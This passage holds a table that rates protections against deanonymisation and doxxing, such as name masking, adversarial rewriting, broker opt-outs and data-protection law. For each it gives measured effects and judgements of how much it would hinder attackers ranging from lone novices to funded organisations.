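The second column of the table below gives what researchers or regulators have measured. The next four columns are judgements of how much each protection would hinder the attackers described earlier.

| Protection | Measured | Lone novice | Online crowd | Skilled investigator | Funded organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names | Best model still identified 85% of an identifiable sample | Little | Little | Little | Little |
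| Adversarial rewriting before posting | 7 of 53 people still identified; about a quarter of the meaning lost | A lot | A lot, unless someone knows the writer | Moderately | Moderately, until models improve |
| Decoys | One volunteer; about 5% more spending | Unclear | May send it after a stranger | Little | Little |
| Deleting old accounts | No effect on cost measured | Moderately | Little once someone has a screenshot | Little | Little |
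| Broker opt-outs | About 35% of listings removed by paid services, 70% by hand | Moderately without an agent, little with one | Little | Little | Little |
| Limits on bulk access | No effect on cost measured | None | Little | None for one target | Moderately for a whole site |
| Doxxing offences | Over 90% compliance with Hong Kong's removal orders; deterrence not measured | A lot if the victim would suspect them | Organisers only | A lot | Little if a state protects it |
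| Data-protection law | Fines issued; effect on deanonymisation not measured | Little | Little | Moderately in the EU | A lot for local employers, little for hostile states |
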